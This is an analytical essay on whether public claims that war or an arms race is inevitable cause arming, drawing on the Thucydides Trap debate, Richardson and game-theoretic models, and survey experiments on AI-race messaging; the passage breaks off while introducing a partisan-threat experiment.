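# Do public claims that a conflict is inevitable cause arms races?

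## The question and how it can be tested

An inevitability claim is a public statement that named powers cannot avoid a war, a rivalry or a race. For example, Soviet doctrine in Stalin's time held that a showdown with the capitalist powers had to come. In *Arms Races and the Coming of the Second World War*, the historian Joseph Maiolo connects that belief with an enormous build-up. Stalin's Five-Year Plans, which forced the growth of heavy industry, were meant to win the showdown as well as build socialism. Japan's army then conquered Manchuria in 1931–32, which Maiolo calls a direct reply to the first Plan, and the Soviet Union armed faster along the Manchurian frontier.

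In this version of events, the expectation of war led the Soviets to build factories, the factories led Japanese officers to invade Manchuria, and the invasion led to more Soviet arms. Critics of inevitability claims have such sequences in mind when they say that talk of certain war causes arms races. But it is hard to establish that the doctrine was the cause here. The Japanese officers were responding to Soviet industry, and Maiolo's account doesn't show them responding to Soviet doctrine. They also wanted Manchuria's raw materials for future wars. And Soviet leaders had real enemies, some of whom had sent troops into Russia after 1917, so they might have built the same factories without a theory of history that predicted war.

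The question is whether public claims that a conflict is inevitable cause governments and companies to arm faster than they would if they faced the same rival and nobody had made such claims.

### What people claim, and what the terms mean

Discussions of the subject tend to conflate three claims. The first is that war will come whatever anyone does. The second is that two powers are bound to compete, whether or not they ever fight. Hanania (2021), in *Graham Allison and the Thucydides Trap Myth*, quotes two well-known scholars who make this second claim. Stephen Walt says the United States and China "will inevitably eye each other warily", and John Mearsheimer in 2006 expected "an intense security competition with considerable potential for war". The third, the race claim, is that a rival is already racing and one's own side must win. It need not mention war, and much of the talk about an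 AI race takes this form.

The three claims have different consequences for policy. Someone convinced that war is certain has a reason to arm by the date they expect it, or to strike early, while someone who expects only rivalry can still sign an arms treaty. Someone who believes a race is under way makes speed the goal. The race claim is also the easiest to check, because it concerns what the rival is doing now, whereas no peacetime observation can refute the claim that war will come eventually.

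In an arms race, two or more rivals build up military capability faster than usual, each largely in response to the other. History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?* describes a clear example from the 1930s. Hitler hoped that Britain and France would not build up their forces while Germany rearmed, but they did so from 1935–36 to deter him, and by 1937 each side was arming in response to the other. Whether such races go on to cause wars is a separate dispute. Lord Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, concluded that "great armaments lead inevitably to war", but the question here is whether public claims that a conflict is inevitable cause arms races.

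A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to make itself safer make another state less safe, so the other state arms too. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, a set of historical summaries from a Harvard research institute, describes an example from the Thirty Years' War. Wallenstein, the Habsburg emperor's general, feared Swedish intervention and planned a Baltic fleet that he regarded as purely defensive. The plan alarmed the Swedish king, Gustavus Adolphus, who came to see a military standoff as "inevitable" and invaded Germany in 1630. A security dilemma can lead states to arm even if nobody publicly claims that conflict is inevitable, so it is a rival to any explanation that relies on such claims.

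The third term, "self-fulfilling prophecy", comes from the sociologist Robert Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). It means a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. His main example is an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is insolvent, so depositors rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails. Merton also briefly gives the example of two nations that believe war between them is "inevitable". Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, stockpiles grow, and "eventually the anticipation of war helps create the actuality".

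Merton names no actual pair of nations, and his war example is weaker than his bank example in one respect. He could stipulate that the bank was solvent, but nobody can establish whether two great powers would have fought anyway. For wars and arms races, the definition therefore has to be slightly broader, covering predictions that could still have turned out either way when they were made as well as those that were plainly false.

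### Four accounts of the same pattern

Suppose that claims of inevitable conflict and military spending rise together. At least four different histories could lie behind that.

According to the prophecy account, claims that war is inevitable cause countries to arm. Leaders or voters hear that war is certain, stop asking whether a bargain is possible, and pay for weapons. The rival hears the claim or sees the weapons and does the same.

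According to the threat account, a dangerous rival causes both the claims that war is inevitable and the arms race. A British politician who said in 1938 that war with Germany was coming, and who voted for more aircraft, could have done both because of what he saw Germany doing. If this account is right, keeping quiet would have saved no money and might have left Britain without some aircraft it turned out to need.

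On the pretext account, the plan to arm comes first, and a ministry or navy uses the claim to win the money for it. Threat inflation, the practice of presenting a rival as stronger, closer or more hostile than the evidence supports, fits this account. Hanania, in *The "Thucydides Trap" Does Not Explain Geopolitics*, a polemical blog post, thinks that theories of great-power war are popular in Washington because they make what security officials already wanted look prudent. But if the legislature would have refused the money without the claim, the claim helped cause the buildup, whatever the speaker's motives. Speakers may also come to believe their own claims, which Merton called "self-hypnosis through one's own propaganda".

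In the warning account, claims of inevitability reduce arming instead of increasing it. The speaker predicts a disaster in order to prevent it, and succeeds either because both sides take fright and hold back or because the rival sees resolve and gives up. Merton mentions this possibility in a footnote as the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so much that it fails to come true. Warnings that reduce arming could still coincide with high arming, because people issue them when a build-up is already under way. Harold Lasswell (1949), in *"Inevitable" War*, thought that belief in a coming third world war might help to bring it on, but that assertions of inevitable peace can also lead to war by inviting aggression.

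Gustavus Adolphus fits at least three of these accounts. He faced a Habsburg army on the Baltic, seems to have believed a clash was coming, and used the danger to lobby for an intervention that also served Swedish expansion. According to the Belfer Center's summary, he accused his enemy of exactly what he was about to do himself.

### Five tests

Each of the tests below calls for a different kind of evidence. The table gives the result to expect if each account is true.

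| Test | Prophecy: the claim causes the arming | Threat: a real danger causes both | Pretext: planned arming causes the claim | Warning: the claim deters or restrains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order in time | The claim comes first; spending then rises above its earlier trend | The rival's moves come first; claim and arming follow in either order | Plans exist before the claim, which appears when money is at stake | Arming is under way when the claim appears, then slows on one side or both |
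| Decision record | In private, leaders give inevitability as their reason | Leaders cite the rival's forces and actions | Leaders give other reasons and discuss the claim as a way to win votes | Leaders cite the danger as a reason for talks, limits or a show of resolve |
| Rival's reaction to the words | The rival's officials cite the words and arm because of them | They respond to forces and pay little attention to speeches | They discount the words as domestic politics and respond to the weapons | They offer reassurance or back down |
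| Similar cases without the claim | Less arming | As much arming | As much arming, under another justification | More arming, or a bolder rival |
| Withdrawal of the claim | Arming slows although the rival has not changed | Arming goes on until the rival changes | Arming goes on under a new justification | Restraint weakens and arming picks up |

Order in time is the weakest of these tests on its own. A speech takes a day, while a battleship takes years to build, so words will usually come before weapons even where a real threat produced both. The test is better at ruling causes out. The Swedish army grew from 15,000 to 45,000 men between 1590 and 1630, and whatever part of that growth came before Wallenstein reached the Baltic cannot have been caused by what Gustavus later said about him.

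The decision record consists of minutes, memoranda and private letters. It is most useful for distinguishing the threat account from the pretext account, because the two predict nearly the same thing in the last two rows of the table. A leader who believes war is inevitable will normally cite the rival's forces as well, so it can be hard to tell which influenced the decision. The most useful documents come from cases where the intelligence and the leader's belief supported different decisions.

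If a public claim that conflict is inevitable leads only the speaker's own side to arm, the result is a build-up rather than an arms race. For the claim to cause a race, the rival must also arm in response to it, or at least in response to weapons that would not exist without it.

Comparing similar cases requires two rivalries that were about equally dangerous, only one of which had public claims that conflict was inevitable. Such pairs are rare. Experiments can avoid this problem by showing the claim to a randomly chosen group and withholding it from others, but the people studied do not command armies.

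Merton uses an example from American labour history to show what can happen when a self-fulfilling belief is abandoned. White trade unionists excluded Black workers on the ground that they were strikebreakers. Where unions began to admit them, Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared, so the exclusion had been producing the "fact" that justified it. Such a clear test is rare in international politics, because governments tend to stop saying war is inevitable once the rival has become less frightening, when the threat account also predicts less arming. A fall in arming after the claim is dropped supports the prophecy account only if the rival has not changed. According to Hanania's blog post, American policy shows the reverse pattern, in which the justification shifted from the Soviet danger to spreading democracy, then to terrorism, then to great-power competition, while military budgets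 stayed large. The pretext account predicts this pattern, but the post gives no spending figures for these periods.

### The Thucydides Trap

The best-known modern claim of this type comes from Graham Allison, a Harvard political scientist and former assistant secretary of defense. He named it after Thucydides' remark that the rise of Athens, and the fear this caused in Sparta, made the Peloponnesian War inevitable. Allison and the Belfer Center looked for every case in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. They found 16, and 12 ended in war. The exceptions include the Cold War and Spain's challenge to Portugal, which the two crowns settled by treaty in 1494.

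Allison does not hold that war between the United States and China is inevitable. According to the Belfer Center's *Destined for War* page, the point of his book is "not to predict the future but to prevent it". In his 2015 article in *The Atlantic*, quoted in the Progressive Policy Institute's *The Thucydides Trap, Updated* (2016), he warns leaders that they will not be able to "hide behind a cloak of inevitability". In the same article he also judged war "more likely than not". That is a claim about odds, but the book's title, *Destined for War*, suggests inevitability, and many more people will have seen the title than the caveats.

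The main objection concerns how Allison chose the cases. The Belfer Center's *Resources and Methodology* page says the project sought the "entire universe of cases" and so avoids selection bias. But it seems doubtful that someone else applying the same rule would arrive at the same 16. The project acknowledges that there is no agreed measure of national power, and a replication team at New York University noted that it never gives formal, measurable definitions of "rising power" or "ruling power". Steve Chan (2021), in *Why Thucydides' Trap Misinforms Sino-American Relations*, calls the selection arbitrary. Japan's economy overtook those of Britain, France and Germany without a war, and China's later overtook all four, but the list includes none of these cases. It also omits the Spanish-American War, which would have added to the violent cases, so the omissions do not all favour Allison.

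Hanania makes a more basic objection, that the project measures how often states fought only among pairs in which one was already challenging the other. He compares this to using the records of the most aggressive men in a bar to predict whether any two strong customers will fight. He also shows that the result depends on which cases are included. The project's website named 14 further candidates, only seven of which ended in war, and adding them changes the count from 12 wars in 16 cases to 19 in 30. A fair coin would produce at least 12 heads in 16 throws about 4 percent of the time and at least 19 in 30 about 10 percent of the time, so the longer list does not pass the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. Allison himself agreed that 16 cases cannot support general laws.

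Other scholars get different answers from similar material. Richard Ned Lebow, in *The Past and Future of War*, started from wars since 1648 rather than from rivalries and concluded that rising and dominant powers rarely fight each other. He and Allison both use a threshold of about a thousand deaths, so much of their disagreement must be about which states count as rising or dominant. *Thucydides' Trap or Alliance Trap?* keeps Allison's 16 cases and sorts them by alliances. Nine of the ten rivalries with alliances ended in war, compared with three of the six without. This suggests a link between alliances and war, but reclassifying a couple of cases would remove most of the gap.

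Even a perfect list would not answer the present question, because Allison counted wars rather than arms races and did not record in which of the 16 rivalries people had publicly called war inevitable. His work is useful here mainly as an example of a claim whose effects one can try to trace. According to Hanania, no more than seven works a year mentioned both China and the Trap up to 2012, and over 500 did in 2019. Allison briefed National Security Council staff in April 2017, and senior officials used the concept to support policies they preferred. Hanania adds that a reader who accepts a 75 percent chance of war has an obvious reason to raise military spending just in case.

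All four accounts find some support in this material. Michael Vlahos, quoted in The American Conservative's *Traps and Avoidable Wars*, takes the prophecy view that the book makes a war likelier by giving it "an aura of inevitability". Hanania takes the pretext view. Mearsheimer's 2006 forecast favours the threat view, since China's growth alarmed him years before the phrase caught on. Allison means his work as a warning, and China's leader has at least adopted the vocabulary. NDTV's *Xi Aims To Overcome 'Thucydides Trap' In Talks With Trump* reports that Xi Jinping asked Donald Trump in May 2026 whether their countries could "overcome the Thucydides trap". In Washington that September, Xi declared that it "can be overcome", which Wang (2026), in *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap*, considers perhaps the most consequential sentence of the visit. Xi's reply is only a verbal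 response to the idea. Choosing between Vlahos and Hanania would require other evidence, such as a record of an official asking for money because of the Trap, or a draft of the same request written before anyone involved had heard of it.

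## Formal models: when words can change how much states arm

Formal models can show whether a public claim can affect arming at all when leaders know that the speakers have motives. It helps to answer this narrower question before looking for documents that might settle the disagreement between Vlahos and Hanania. Anyone who builds a model has to state what each side wants, knows and expects, so one can look for which of these assumptions a public claim would have to change before anyone bought more weapons.

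### Richardson's equations

The best-known mathematical model of an arms race comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who began writing the causes of war as equations while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the equations as follows, with x and y as the arms of two countries:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

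dy/dt = lx − by + h

The left side of the first equation, dx/dt, is the rate at which the first country's arms are growing. The term ky is its reaction to the rival's arms. Britain's rule before 1914 of keeping a fleet as large as the next two navies combined was one such reaction. Richardson called the term −ax fatigue, meaning that the arms a country already has slow further growth because they are expensive. The constant g is grievance, which pushes arms up even if the rival has none. A negative g represents goodwill. In the second equation, l, b and h are the second country's reaction, fatigue and grievance constants.

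The two levels stop changing when both right-hand sides equal zero, which happens at

x* = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl) and y* = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl).

If ab > kl, fatigue outweighs mutual reaction and the countries return to these levels after any disturbance. If kl > ab and both have grievances, their arms grow without limit. The formula then gives negative levels of arms, which have no meaning.

A claim that war is inevitable could raise g, by making people hostile to the rival however many arms it has, or k, by making each rival ship seem certain to be used. Which of the two it raises matters a great deal. The table starts from a = b = 1, k = l = 0.5 and g = h = 1, and changes one thing at a time.

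| Change | First country settles at | Second country settles at |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 |
| g rises to 1.5 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| k alone rises to 0.9 | 3.45 | 2.73 |
| k and l both rise to 0.9 | 10 | 10 |
| k and l both reach 1 or more | No stable level | No stable level |
| g and h both fall to 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

When g rises by 0.5, the first country adds 0.5 of its own accord. The rival responds by adding 0.25, the first country then adds another 0.125, and the responses soon shrink to almost nothing. Three-quarters of the first country's increase is not a response to the rival, so this is mostly a build-up by one side. When k and l both rise, each side responds more strongly and the total is five times what it was. The effect also depends on how high k and l already are. Moving them from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts each country from 2 to 2.5, while moving them from 0.8 to 0.9 lifts each from 5 to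 10. The same speech could therefore increase arms much more in a tense rivalry than in a calm one.

The large effect is also slow. If k and l jump to 0.9, the levels reach only about 2.8 after one unit of time and take about seven units to get halfway from 2 to 10. Comparing budgets shortly before and after a speech would therefore miss most of its eventual effect.

The last row of the table corresponds to the warning account, in which talk of disaster makes both sides more conciliatory. So the equations don't determine whether a claim raises or lowers arming. They can also produce a race without a claim or even ill will, which is a version of the security dilemma. With k = l = 1.1 and goodwill on both sides (g = h = −1), two countries that each start above 10 will race, while two that each start below 10 will disarm.

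Some recent mathematical models include talk directly. Martynyuk, Stamov and Stamova (2025), in *Novel estimates of the impact of hostility on the equilibrium stability*, let g and h vary with public opinion, which they say the media shape. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, treat propaganda as part of hostility and warn that unlimited propaganda leads to "exponential growth toward war". But this result assumes that propaganda adds to hostility, which is the point in dispute here.

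Their result about delay is more informative. Even if ab > kl, the balance fails when countries take too long to react, and arms levels then rise and fall in widening cycles. With the starting values above, the longest safe delay under Faria and Martynyuk's formula is about 1.05 units of time. Raising k and l to 0.9 cuts it to about 0.83. In the version with constant grievances, g and h don't appear in the formula, so here too a claim that changes how countries react to each other's weapons is more dangerous than one that only makes them angrier.

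Richardson said his equations described "what people would do if they did not stop to think", a remark that Smith calls enigmatic. It points to the model's main limitation for this question, which is that the countries in it have no beliefs. They therefore cannot doubt a speaker or wonder whether their rival believed him. Game theory, which models the choices of players who try to anticipate each other, can represent both.

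### The choice between arming and restraint

Suppose two governments must each choose between arming and restraint without knowing the other's choice. The numbers show how much the first government values each result.

| | Rival restrains | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Arm | 3 | 2 |

Both governments like mutual restraint best, and the worst outcome for each is to be the only one without new weapons. Economists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to the plan. Let q be the probability that the rival restrains. Restraint is worth 4q on average, and arming is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. Restraint is better only if 4q > 2 + q, that is, if q is above two-thirds.

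A government that is 75 percent confident in its rival will not arm. If a claim that conflict is inevitable lowers its confidence by only ten points, to 65 percent, it will arm. A government that starts at 95 percent can lose twenty points and still not arm. One that starts at 50 percent is already arming, so the claim does not change its decision.

The claim can lead the rival to arm even if the rival does not believe it, as long as it thinks the first government does. Once the rival expects the first government to arm, its own q drops towards zero and it arms as well. This is possible because the two choices are strategic complements, meaning that each government finds arming more attractive when the other is more likely to arm.

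A claim that war is inevitable can also change the payoffs without changing a government's estimate of what its rival will do, because being caught without weapons is worse if a war is coming. If the payoff for restraining alone falls from 0 to −4, the confidence a government needs that its rival will restrain rises from two-thirds to six-sevenths, or about 86 percent. A government that is 80 percent confident would then switch from restraining to arming.

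If arming alone is worth 5 rather than 3, arming is better whether the rival restrains (5 against 4) or arms (2 against 0). This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which no estimate of what the rival will do makes restraint worthwhile. Both sides would arm even without public claims, so a claim that only lowers q changes nothing. Besides hostile rivals and frightening speeches, the prophecy account therefore requires governments that would prefer mutual restraint to getting ahead and that are close to the point where they stop trusting each other.

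### How a few committed armers can unravel restraint

In the stag hunt above, both governments know the payoffs, but real governments don't know how much their rivals want weapons. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that even a slight suspicion that a rival wants weapons can cause a race.

In their model, mutual restraint is worth 0. A government that restrains while its rival arms loses d, and one that arms alone gains μ. Arming costs c, which differs between governments and which only the government itself knows. (The stag hunt table above is the case c = 2, μ = 1 and d = 4, with 4 added to every result.) If p is the probability that the rival arms, a government arms when

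c ≤ (1 − p)μ + pd.

A government arms whatever its rival does if its c is below μ. Such committed armers can be very rare in the model. For example, if c is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 3, d is 4 and μ is 0.03, only 1 percent of possible governments are committed armers.

But a government whose cost is slightly above 0.03 faces that 1 percent risk of being left exposed if it restrains itself, and for any cost up to about 0.07 the risk is not worth taking. That brings the share of governments that arm to 2.3 percent. Every government can work this out, so those with slightly higher costs now face a 2.3 percent risk, and some of them arm too. The share rises to 4.1 percent, then 6.4, then 9.5. After twelve steps of this reasoning every government arms, so the two governments race even though both would almost certainly have been happy with mutual restraint.

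This reasoning leads every government to arm only if enough of them have low costs. Baliga and Sjöström express this as a multiplier condition. Let F(c) be the share of governments whose cost is no higher than c. Every government arms, however small μ is, if F(c)d ≥ c for every possible cost c. That is, each government's cost of arming must be no greater than the loss it would expect if every government with the same or a lower cost armed.

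Suppose instead that low costs are rare, with F(c) = (c/3)² and μ = 0.3, so that committed armers again make up 1 percent. The process can then stop when about 1.4 percent of governments arm. A public claim could do the most damage in this case. If a race claim persuaded both sides that getting ahead was worth 0.7 instead of 0.3, committed armers would make up 5.4 percent, and the process would not stop until everyone armed. In the uniform example, the claim would have made no difference because everyone was arming without it.

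In the same paper, Baliga and Sjöström find a more hopeful result when the two governments can exchange messages before they choose. If committed armers are rare enough, there is an equilibrium (a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing) in which a race is very unlikely. Most governments send a friendly message and restrain if they get one back. The toughest, who are the committed armers, also send a friendly message, because they want the rival to stay unarmed while they arm. Only the fairly tough send a hostile message, because they care most about matching the rival's choice and a hostile message removes their uncertainty about what it will be. If both messages are hostile, both governments restrain, because each has learned that the other is not a committed armer. If only one is hostile, both arm.

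So hostile language does not always mean that a government intends to arm whatever happens, and friendly language can hide that intention. Baliga and Sjöström mention Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded arms control agreements with it, and Hitler, who signed a naval agreement in 1935 that he did not mean to keep. These cases illustrate the equilibrium but hardly test it, because almost any leader would fit one of the types in hindsight.

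### A hawkish outsider speaks in public

Claims that war is inevitable often come from people who don't control the decision to arm, such as scholars, retired officers or party politicians. Baliga and Sjöström added an outsider of this kind to their model in *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012). Countries A and B each have a leader who chooses between a hawkish and a dovish action. The outsider can only send a message that both leaders hear. He wants A to be hawkish and B to be dovish, and everyone knows this. He also knows A's leader well enough to predict what that leader will do.

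The argument is that both leaders will react to the outsider's message, even though A's leader learns nothing about B from it and B's leader knows that the outsider likes conflict.

1. If A's leader is very tough or very peaceful, no message will change what A does. The outsider then keeps quiet, because a provocation would only make B more hawkish.
2. He therefore sends the hostile message only when A's leader is a wavering moderate, who would restrain if B seemed calm and would arm if B seemed likely to arm.
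3. When B's leader hears the message, he infers that A's leader is a moderate who is about to arm out of fear. B arms too, unless its leader is so peaceful that he would never arm.
4. A's leader expects this reaction, so he arms, and B's leader turns out to have been right.

For example, suppose d = 4 and μ = 1, as before, and each leader's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 5. Without the outsider, each leader arms half the time, so both arm in 25 percent of cases and neither arms in 25 percent. With the outsider, both arm in about 42 percent of cases and neither arms in about 13 percent, even though he sends the hostile message only about 13 percent of the time.

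Part of the damage comes from the provocateur's silence. When he says nothing, B's leader concludes that A's leader is not a wavering moderate, the type who would have held back if nobody had stirred things up. A then looks more dangerous than before, and B is more likely to arm even though no provocation has taken place. Adding a second provocateur in country B may raise or lower the chance of peace, because his speech or silence gives A's leader information about B.

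All this depends on the choices being strategic complements, which in the model means d > μ. If μ > d, they are strategic substitutes, and a leader who expects the rival to arm becomes more inclined to back down. The outsider's message would then make B more hawkish and A more dovish, the reverse of what he wants, so he would never send it and his talk has no effect. A pacifist in country A can influence events instead. By holding something like a peace rally, he shows that A will back down, which makes A more dovish and B more hawkish.

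Whether choices are complements or substitutes depends partly on the weapons. Using a bargaining model in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) find that choices are complements when the losses from conflict are small and the advantage of moving first is large, and substitutes otherwise. The provocation equilibrium in the 2012 model still exists if there is a small chance that B will respond to hostility by backing down. If that chance is large, the equilibrium no longer exists, because A's leader no longer fears that B will arm.

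The outsider in this model has private knowledge of his own country's leader, and his words matter because they reveal some of it. An intelligence chief or a cabinet minister might fit, but a professor with a theory about rising powers probably would not. The paper's examples also go well beyond speeches, and include Ariel Sharon's visit to the Temple Mount in 2000 and the 2001 attack on India's parliament by militants with links to Pakistan's intelligence agency. Such an attack gives a government reasons to mobilise that are unrelated to what it reveals about the other side's leader. The examples don't show that a statement alone has had the same kind of effect, although the model shows how it could.

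### Is talk too cheap to matter?

Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it takes no resources and doesn't bind the sender. There is a good argument that sensible governments should ignore such messages. As Baliga and Sjöström report, the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out that in a stag hunt like this one, each player wants the other to cooperate whatever he plans to do himself. A government would say "we will not arm" whether or not it planned to arm, so the statement is no evidence of its plans. The same argument applies to claims that war is inevitable. An admiral known to want ships will say that war is coming whether or not he believes it, so his claim is no evidence that war is coming.

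This objection is strong against the idea that governments learn about a threat from public claims, but weaker against the idea that claims coordinate what governments expect of each other. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 0 and 2, mutual restraint and mutual arming are both stable, because neither side gains by changing course alone. Anything that both sides notice, and that each expects the other to act on, can move them from mutual restraint to mutual arming, even if it contains no news about either side's forces. Public statements can therefore have an effect that private warnings lack. If an adviser tells A's leader in private that war is certain, B doesn't hear it and has no reason to change what it expects of A.

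In the 2012 model, the message does need to carry some information, because there is only one equilibrium without the outsider. That information is about how nervous A's leader is, not about the danger from B. A's leader learns nothing new from the message, but he reacts to it because he expects B to react.

The reply also has a weakness. Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that their model always has a second equilibrium, in which everyone ignores the outsider and behaves as if he had never spoken. Each leader is right to ignore him as long as the other does. So the theory shows that rational leaders could respond to such talk, but not that they would.

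Baliga and Sjöström consider a leader who gains popularity at home by responding to a provocation with toughness. If this reward is larger than d − μ, and the distribution of costs meets some further conditions, there is no longer an equilibrium in which everyone ignores the outsider. On this view, whether a claim of inevitable war leads to arming may depend less on how convincing it is than on whether voters punish leaders who appear to ignore it. A leader who faces no such punishment can ignore the claim if he thinks his rival will too.

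### What the models cannot show

We can't learn from these models whether real claims change what leaders believe, or by how much. The rise in k from 0.5 to 0.9 and the fall in confidence from 75 to 65 percent were inputs to the calculations. Someone who thinks cabinets ignore speeches could keep k at 0.5 and confidence at 75 percent, and the mathematics would be just as sound.

Even the simplest quantities are hard to measure. Richardson took the exponential growth in the two European alliances' military spending from 1908 to 1914 as support for his equations. Smith explains that this is weak evidence, because pressures inside each country could have produced the same growth, as could both sides responding to a third party. He also notes that most surveys of later studies find only limited evidence for stable reactions of the kind Richardson described. India and Pakistan looked like a better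 case from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers. If researchers struggle to estimate k at all, they are unlikely to detect a change in k caused by a speech.

The game models also rest on an assumption about why states arm. Baliga and Sjöström say they assume that mistrust is the problem, and that their 2004 paper cannot settle the argument with people who think wars happen because nobody deterred the aggressor. The paper treats each country as a single decision-maker with fixed preferences, which leaves out the ministries and lobbies of the pretext account. The players also choose only once, at the same time, so the model cannot represent preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later.

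To apply the two-thirds threshold to a real decision, a researcher would need to know how confident the leaders were before and after they heard the claim. Cabinet minutes rarely contain probabilities, but an experimenter can ask for them directly.

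## Experiments on citizens and on players in conflict games

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, came closest to testing a race claim in a randomised experiment. They surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT's release, so their results are now mostly of historical interest. But the design shows how hard it is to isolate a claim's effect.

### Messages about an AI race

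Every respondent first read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, with the United States and China spending billions of dollars on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and other purposes. Zhang and Dafoe then randomly divided the sample into four groups of about 500. One group read nothing more, and the other three each read one further message.

- The nationalist message reported that some military and technology leaders wanted the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo in which a National Security Council official compared China's programme to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.
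- The war-risks message warned that both countries might rush to deploy systems they could not control, with catastrophic accidents as a result. It ended with Elon Musk's warning that national competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war.
- The common-humanity message used the same warning about accidents but ended with Stephen Hawking, who said that AI could be the worst event in the history of civilisation and that good management could make it a benefit to the world.

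Respondents then said how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the race worse. The averages below are on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They are calculated from the published percentages, with "don't know" answers given the overall average, as in Zhang and Dafoe's analysis.

| What the group read | Agree | Disagree | Average |
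|---|---|---|---|
| Statement that a race is beginning, nothing more | 49% | 14% | 0.61 |
| The same, plus the nationalist message | 48% | 17% | 0.54 |
| The same, plus the war-risks message | 46% | 20% | 0.45 |
| The same, plus the common-humanity message | 50% | 13% | 0.60 |

Zhang and Dafoe report that the war-risks message reduced agreement by 27 percent. This is a relative fall, from about 0.61 to about 0.45, or roughly 0.17 points on a scale that spans four points. The share who agreed was only three percentage points lower.

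The warning account predicts this sort of effect, but the evidence for it is thin. By a rough calculation, the margin of error for each comparison is about 0.15 points, and the fall only just exceeds it. There were also six comparisons, because respondents answered a separate question about cooperating with China. If the six were independent and none of the messages had any effect, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be about one in four. The common-humanity message contained the same paragraph about accidents and had almost no effect, so the difference was due either to Musk's remark about a world war or to chance.

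The nationalist message didn't significantly change support for military AI or for cooperation. Given the margin of error, its effect on support for military AI could be anywhere from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of a little under 0.1, so Zhang and Dafoe can rule out a large increase but not a small one. People may also have already believed most of the message. Elsewhere in the survey, 53 percent of those asked about Chinese AI research rated it above average or the best in the world, compared with 46 percent of those asked about American research.

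A bigger problem is that the control group had also read that a race was beginning. Its 49 percent support might have been higher or lower without that sentence. The study therefore measures what a further message adds to a race claim. Measuring the effect of the race claim itself would have required a fifth group that answered the questions without reading about a race.

### If other countries build the weapons first

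More recent polling shows that many Americans' views on AI weapons depend on what other countries do. Vigers and Lall, in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, report that 39 percent of Americans supported the United States developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48 percent opposed it. When the polling firm Gallup asked about a situation in which other countries had developed such weapons first, 53 percent supported it and 32 percent opposed it. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* adds that Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025, and that strong support rose by 13 points to 25 percent. Although the Axios headline names China, both articles describe the question as being about other countries in general.

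These answers fit the idea of strategic complements. About 39 percent of the public want the weapons whatever a rival does, and 32 percent oppose them even if a rival goes first. The net shift of 14 points comes from people who resemble the wavering governments in the stag hunt, which arm only if they expect the other side to.

A politician who makes a race claim would probably move fewer people than that, because Gallup asked people to suppose that rivals have the weapons, whereas a politician has to convince them. If half the audience believed the claim, and belief had the same effect as Gallup's supposition, support would rise by about 7 points. The effect would be smaller still if many people already assume that rivals are building such weapons. That seems likely, since 87 percent told Gallup that foreign governments were at least somewhat likely to use AI to attack the United States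 within two decades. Neither article makes clear whether the same people answered both questions. If they did, people who had just opposed a weapon may have taken the follow-up as an invitation to make an exception.

Americans also care about leading in AI more generally. In a survey by the research organisation RAND, *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 percent of 2,000 respondents rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10, and the same share rated their concern about China taking the lead that highly. RAND emphasises how closely these answers match the White House's AI Action Plan, which describes a race for global dominance. The plan can't have caused the answers, because it appeared in July 2025 and the interviews took place that spring. Earlier claims of a race might have caused them, or the administration and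 the public might have reached the same view separately.

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States, in January 2026. They asked how appropriate people found six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. People who expected AI to benefit society were the most supportive, and those with more hawkish views on military force were also more supportive than average. The fully autonomous lethal system had the least support in every country. Rocco, in *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons*, reports a similar result from an American poll for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in which 75 percent wanted meaningful human judgment in decisions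 to use lethal force.

Jungherr and colleagues had expected people who saw more risk in AI to support its military use less, but those people supported it more. One explanation they suggest is that some people see dangerous technology as something their country needs. If so, warnings about AI could increase support for military AI among some listeners, which is the opposite of what the war-risks message did in 2018. But the nine-country survey is correlational. It compares people who already held different views, and its risk questions were about unemployment, political manipulation and loss of control, not about a race.

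### Telling people that the risk of war has risen

In 2019 the political scientist Rachel Myrick ran an experiment with a message closer to a claim about war. She gave Americans a summary of official intelligence warnings about China, attributed either to nonpartisan experts or to the Trump administration. She was studying whether a foreign threat unites Democrats and Republicans, and concluded that it could divide them further when a partisan leader delivers the message. *Do external threats increase bipartisanship in the United States?* reports a repeat of her experiment in September 2023 with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans, which added a version attributed to the Biden administration.

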